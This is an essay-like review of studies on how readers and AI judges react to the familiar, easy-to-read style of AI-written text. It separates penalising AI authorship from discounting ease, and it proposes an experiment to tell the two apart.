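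But readers have to think of the theory while reading, and there is some evidence that they don't. In a study of 81 people by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, participants who saw no information about the evidence behind a text rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. These readers did not treat polish as suspicious, but they also had no way to check the facts, so the result does not show that ease of reading misled them.

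*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* is a greater problem for the idea of a ready lay theory. In this 2025 study, participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. Yet they tended to think a person had written whichever text they found easier. People who reason like this will not attribute the ease to AI style, because they take ease as a sign of a human author.

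The tendency was weaker among participants who received feedback on their guesses, so people can apparently learn a different connection, as they did in Unkelbach's experiments on truth. Raters who know that both answers come from an AI don't need to guess. But they may not believe that AI text tends to be easy to read, and they would need that belief to explain why the text is easy to read.

### Why they might go on using the ease

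A rater who has read thousands of answers with a short introduction, a bulleted list and a friendly last line may come to think that good answers look like this, and would then have no reason to discount the style. The teachers who gave credit for neat handwriting were in a similar position.

A reader who knows that an AI helped write a text may still count ease of reading in its favour. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), researchers told readers how much of a text an AI had contributed. One reader, told that the figure was 50%, praised the AI for clear explanations that made the text easier to understand. This is only one comment, but 183 responses in the study described the AI's role as appropriate or helpful, particularly when its contribution was small.

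Raters who enjoy easy text may also keep enjoying it after they learn why it is easy. Developers often ask raters which answer they prefer, and raters have no obvious reason to ignore their enjoyment when they choose.

A rater who discounts the ease may still make the same choices. If a familiar style adds half a point to a rater's opinion of any answer, and the same model wrote both answers, each gains half a point and discounting takes it away from each. The rater's choice depends on the gap between the answers, which stays the same. Discounting should therefore matter most when one answer's style is more familiar than the other's, for instance when different models wrote them.

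Discounting can also go wrong when two answers share a style. One may be easier to read because it explains the point better. A rater who distrusts all ease of reading will ignore this useful evidence without removing any bias.

### How a penalty differs from discounting

Raters who give lower scores to text they recognise as AI writing may be discounting its ease or simply penalising AI authorship. An equation helps to separate these possibilities:

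rating = a + b(ease) + c(recognised) + d(ease × recognised)

Here "recognised" is 1 if the rater recognises the style and 0 otherwise, and ease is 0 for a text that gives no feeling of ease. Each unit of ease adds b points when the rater does not recognise the style. Recognition changes the score of every text by c points, however easy the text is, and changes the value of each unit of ease by d points, to b + d. Both c and d can be negative.

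A pure penalty makes c negative and leaves d at zero. Partial discounting makes d negative but keeps b + d above zero, which would be reasonable if ease still carries some information about quality, as it did in the earlier example with probabilities. Full discounting makes b + d zero, so ease no longer affects the rating. If b + d is negative, the rater has overcorrected and gives easier texts lower scores.

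The table shows an invented case with three answers. Without recognition, a is 3 and b is 0.5. With the penalty, c is −1. In the last two columns, c is 0, and d is −0.5 under full discounting and −0.75 under overcorrection.

| Ease of the answer | Style not recognised | Pure penalty | Full discounting | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
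| 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The penalty and full discounting both lower the average by one point, so readers can't tell them apart if a study reports only averages. But the penalty takes one point from every answer, while full discounting takes two points from the easiest answer and none from the hardest.

A rater who applies a penalty to recognised answers still ranks the easiest of three such answers first, so training on those preferences still rewards ease. A rater who fully discounts ease gives all three the same score and has to choose on other grounds.

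The value of c depends on where the ease scale has its zero. If a researcher scored the same three answers as −2, 0 and 2, c would be −1 under full discounting, which looks like a penalty although the rater applied none. The value of d would still be −0.5, so d is safer to interpret, provided that the ratings are not bunched at the top or bottom of the scale.

Clear writing is also easier to process, so to measure discounting accurately, researchers would have to vary the ease that comes from familiarity separately from ease from other sources.

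### Experiments that label text as human or AI

The easiest way to look for a penalty is to show people the same text with different labels. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of these and asked 556 people which of two passages better matched the intended style.

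Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The passages were the same in all three conditions, so the labels must have caused these changes. But the researchers did not measure how easy people found each passage, so the results can't distinguish c from d.

The labels also named Queneau, so some people may have chosen his passages out of respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin tried more evenly matched labels, but only with AI judges.

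Readers apparently relied less on the authorship labels when they could check the text against a clear rule. One exercise avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Only 6 of 33 people chose that attempt when the label said a human had written it, compared with 12 of 31 when the label was correct, though these groups are small.

The penalty does not always appear. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was labelled with a human author, with Claude, or with no author. Among the 254 people in the main analysis, the average evaluation on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. The differences were not reliable. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true gap between the human and AI labels between 0.64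 points in favour of the human and 0.24 in favour of the AI, so a modest penalty is still possible.

The label's effect also varied with participants' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend a story when it was labelled as written by Claude, but those who were positive about AI were not. In the equation, c may be negative for some raters and close to zero for others, so a developer who hired only AI enthusiasts might see no penalty.

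The labels did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Typical estimates were 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 minutes for the AI. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, even among those who had seen the AI label. Valuing effort is different from discounting the ease of reading, because it concerns how easy the text was to write. A reader may think less of a story because it took no effort to write, without considering why it was pleasant to read.

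In research on news, readers' reactions also look more like a penalty. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. They also cite a 2025 paper by Spearing and others in which warnings that AI makes mistakes reduced people's trust in the system, but people who then read a misleading article relied on it as much as before. Fang and colleagues' general caution about music failed in a similar way.

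### Poems and stories that people like because they are easy

People often cite Porter and Machery's 2024 study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, as evidence that readers like AI text for its simplicity. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote poems in the style of authors such as Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. The researchers had 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet.

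Readers preferred the imitations. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, summarise Porter and Machery's explanation that the AI poems were more straightforward and accessible. Readers then often took their liking for a poem as a sign that a person had written it. eWeek reports that people viewed the poems more negatively when told that an AI had written them than when told that a person had.

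These findings could reflect discounting, in which ease makes people like a poem until they learn that it came from a machine, or a penalty for AI authorship that has nothing to do with ease. To choose between the two, researchers would need to know whether the label lowered ratings more for the easiest poems. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) also describes the questions about authorship and liking as belonging to separate experiments, so the study cannot show whether a reader who recognised an AI poem gave its ease less weight.

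An experiment by Klinge and colleagues shows how much may depend on what readers think ease means. They took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Then 101 people, without knowing who had written the stories, said which in a pair was more enjoyable and which was kitschier. People disagree about what "kitsch" means, so each participant first chose one of four definitions.

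Participants favoured the AI story in 67% of their choices. Among those who defined kitsch as writing that is easy to read and instantly accessible, the estimated chance of enjoying the AI story more rose from 52% when they found the human story kitschier to 80% when they found the AI story kitschier. Among those who defined kitsch as bad art, it fell from 90.7% to 28.6%.

So people who noticed that a story was easy and conventional did not necessarily judge it worse for that. This fits Schwarz's argument that lay theories determine what people conclude from ease. A rater who thinks a house style is clear might reward the same features that a rater who thinks it is lazy would mark down.

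The evidence is limited, though. Only 17 people chose the definition based on ease, and because everyone chose their own definition, the groups may have differed in taste to begin with. The result for "bad art" is also nearly circular, because people seldom enjoy the story they have just called the worse one. A better experiment would assign the definitions at random.

### Words that give the style away

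Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied word choice, which is narrower than a whole style. They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "underscore", that ChatGPT overuses and that have recently become much more common in scientific abstracts. They then asked people in India to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with several of these words and one without.

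Juzek and Ward had expected people to favour the overused words. Instead, people chose the version without them roughly 58% of the time when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, and showed no clear preference when it did not. The researchers suspect that publicity about "delve" had made some participants wary of it. But they split the results this way only after noticing how often the word had turned up. They had also forced ChatGPT to use words that did not always suit the abstract, so some of those versions may simply have been worse.

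Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), used a better method. A Llama model wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract from the same keywords. The researchers excluded the 21 notorious words and picked the versions with the most and the fewest of the other words that the model favoured after training on human feedback. The participants came from countries where developers often hire raters, and most were from Africa.

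Across 4,039 choices, people showed a small but reliable preference for the version with more of the model's favoured words, choosing it 52.4% of the time. When that version contained "nuanced", however, they chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% when it did not. This finding was unplanned, but it resembles the earlier one for "delve". Words typical of a model seem to help a text slightly until one of them is conspicuous.

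As in the toner study, raters may have recognised the cause and discounted it too heavily. A simpler explanation is that they were tired of the word. The data fit both explanations, since the researchers did not ask how easy the abstracts were to read.

These studies also come closest to testing the common complaint that readers are tired of AI style. No study appears to have followed the same readers for weeks or months to see whether they like a style less as they read more of it. If readers did come to like it less, boredom would be an obvious explanation, and people can be bored by a style without having any theory about why it is easy to read.

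Inattention may be a larger problem than boredom. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. They suggest hurried raters may use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, the raters who rely most on a familiar style are also the least likely to discount it, since Menon and Raghubir's work suggests that discounting takes attention.

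### Readers with training in writing

Experienced writers might recognise a familiar style and discount it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers from leading creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups saw pairs of short excerpts imitating a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI, without being told which was which.

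When the AI had only instructions and examples, the two groups disagreed. The trained readers' odds of choosing the AI excerpt as the better writing were about 0.13 to 1, while the general readers' odds were 1.82 to 1. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred the AI's writing. The trained readers' odds rose to 1.87 to 1 and the general readers' to 5.42 to 1. Detection software identified 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of the new ones.

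Chakrabarty and colleagues report that, before the extra training, text with a higher detection score did much worse with the trained readers. This is consistent with experts reacting against a recognisable AI style, but the score adds almost no new information about why they disliked these excerpts. The software separated human and AI excerpts almost perfectly, so its score was nearly a record of who wrote the text. Converted to odds, the score's reported effect on quality judgments is 0.13, the same as the figure for AI authorship.

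The experts could have reached their verdict without discounting anything. Clichés are a fault in literary writing, and their density accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and the trained readers' preferences. The researchers also did not ask readers whether they had recognised AI text or how easy it was to read. It would be evidence of discounting if an expert marked an excerpt down because it was effortless to read, but not if the expert found it tiresome.

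The general readers are more like the raters who produce much of the preference data, and they liked the recognisable AI style. Either they did not recognise it, or recognising it did not put them off.

### Raters who feel watched

Some raters work for a company that may check their answers, while others compare chatbots at home out of curiosity. *Thinking of oneself as an object of observation* (Noah, Schul and Mayo, 2018) gives a reason to expect these groups to treat ease differently. In six experiments, people relied less on feelings such as ease when they imagined themselves through an outsider's eyes than when they took their own point of view.

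In one of the experiments, people in the outsider's frame of mind still felt the ease, but it influenced them less. In two others, taking part in a laboratory study was enough to produce something like this state. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how much ease affects people reading on their own.

A hired rater who expects a supervisor to check their work may also feel observed, so ease might affect their choices less than it affects those of a casual visitor to Chatbot Arena. This would make b smaller in the equation for every text, including text in a style the rater has never seen. It would look like discounting in the data, even though the rater had not traced the ease to any cause.

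Nobody has run this comparison with people who rate AI answers, and a company that monitors speed may push raters towards quick impressions. Raters who feel observed may also look for reasons they could defend to a supervisor. Headings and lists are easy to point to, so they might rely less on the feeling of ease and more on the formatting that helped create it.

### An experiment that would help to decide

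The main weakness of the existing studies is that people who recognise AI style differ from other people in many ways. They may use chatbots more, care more about writing or have stronger opinions about AI. Researchers could avoid this problem by familiarising raters with the style as part of the study.

Researchers could begin with two new styles that are equally clear but differ in vocabulary, sentence rhythm and layout. Over a week, half of the raters would read 200 short answers in the first style and the other half would read 200 in the second. Everyone would then rate the same new answers, each written in both styles with identical content, but each rater would see only one version of each answer. Since each style would be familiar to half of the raters and new to the rest, any overall advantage for the familiar style could not come from the content or from one style being better.

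Before the ratings, the researchers would divide the raters at random into four groups. One group would hear nothing. Another would learn that an AI wrote all the answers. A third would hear only that they had read a lot of text in one of the styles, and the fourth would also hear that this practice makes the style easier to read, whatever its quality. Unlike Fang and colleagues, the researchers should not ask anyone to ignore the feeling. The theories lead to different predictions for the familiar style's lead over the new one:

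| What raters hear | If they discount ease they can explain | If they only penalise AI text | If they like what they recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A lead | A lead | A lead |
| An AI wrote everything | The same lead | The same lead, with lower ratings for both styles | The same lead |
| They have read a lot in this style | The same lead or a smaller one | The same lead | The same lead or a larger one |
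| Their reading has made this style easier | Little or no lead | The same lead | The same lead or a larger one |

If the familiar style scored lower than the new one only in the last group, the raters would have overcorrected, but if it scored lower in every group, they were probably bored with it. The researchers could test whether raters still enjoy the familiar style after the explanation by asking some raters how well written each answer is and others how much they enjoyed it. If ease is pleasant in itself, the explanation should reduce the familiar style's lead in writing quality more than its lead in enjoyment.

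They would also have to measure ease without drawing attention to it. Separate raters with the same week of practice could report how easy each answer was, while the main group gave only ratings. The answers should appear all at once, because *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that how fast AI text appears on screen affects how comfortable it is to read.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose raters compare one answer in each style, and those given no explanation choose the familiar style 55% of the time, while those given a good explanation choose it 50% of the time. By a standard calculation, each group would need to make about 1,560 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the starting preference were only 52.4%, as it was for the overused words, each group would need about 6,800. Both figures assume that every choice is independent, but each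 rater makes many choices, so the real numbers would be higher.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to compare answers. Training can make such a judge favour predictable text directly, without any feeling of ease. The judge would then have no feeling to attribute to another cause, and telling it why the text is easy to read would only add to its instructions.

Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and others in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text that the judges could easily predict. But their own experiment suggests that later training may add little to this preference. They asked two families of small models, at each stage of training, which of two stories was better. Training had made the models' own stories more predictable, but no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one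 percentage point. The data are still consistent with an increase of up to about five points when the stories differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

AI judges can also penalise AI authorship, and more heavily than people do. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, 13 models chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when they were swapped. The gap was 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for the human readers.
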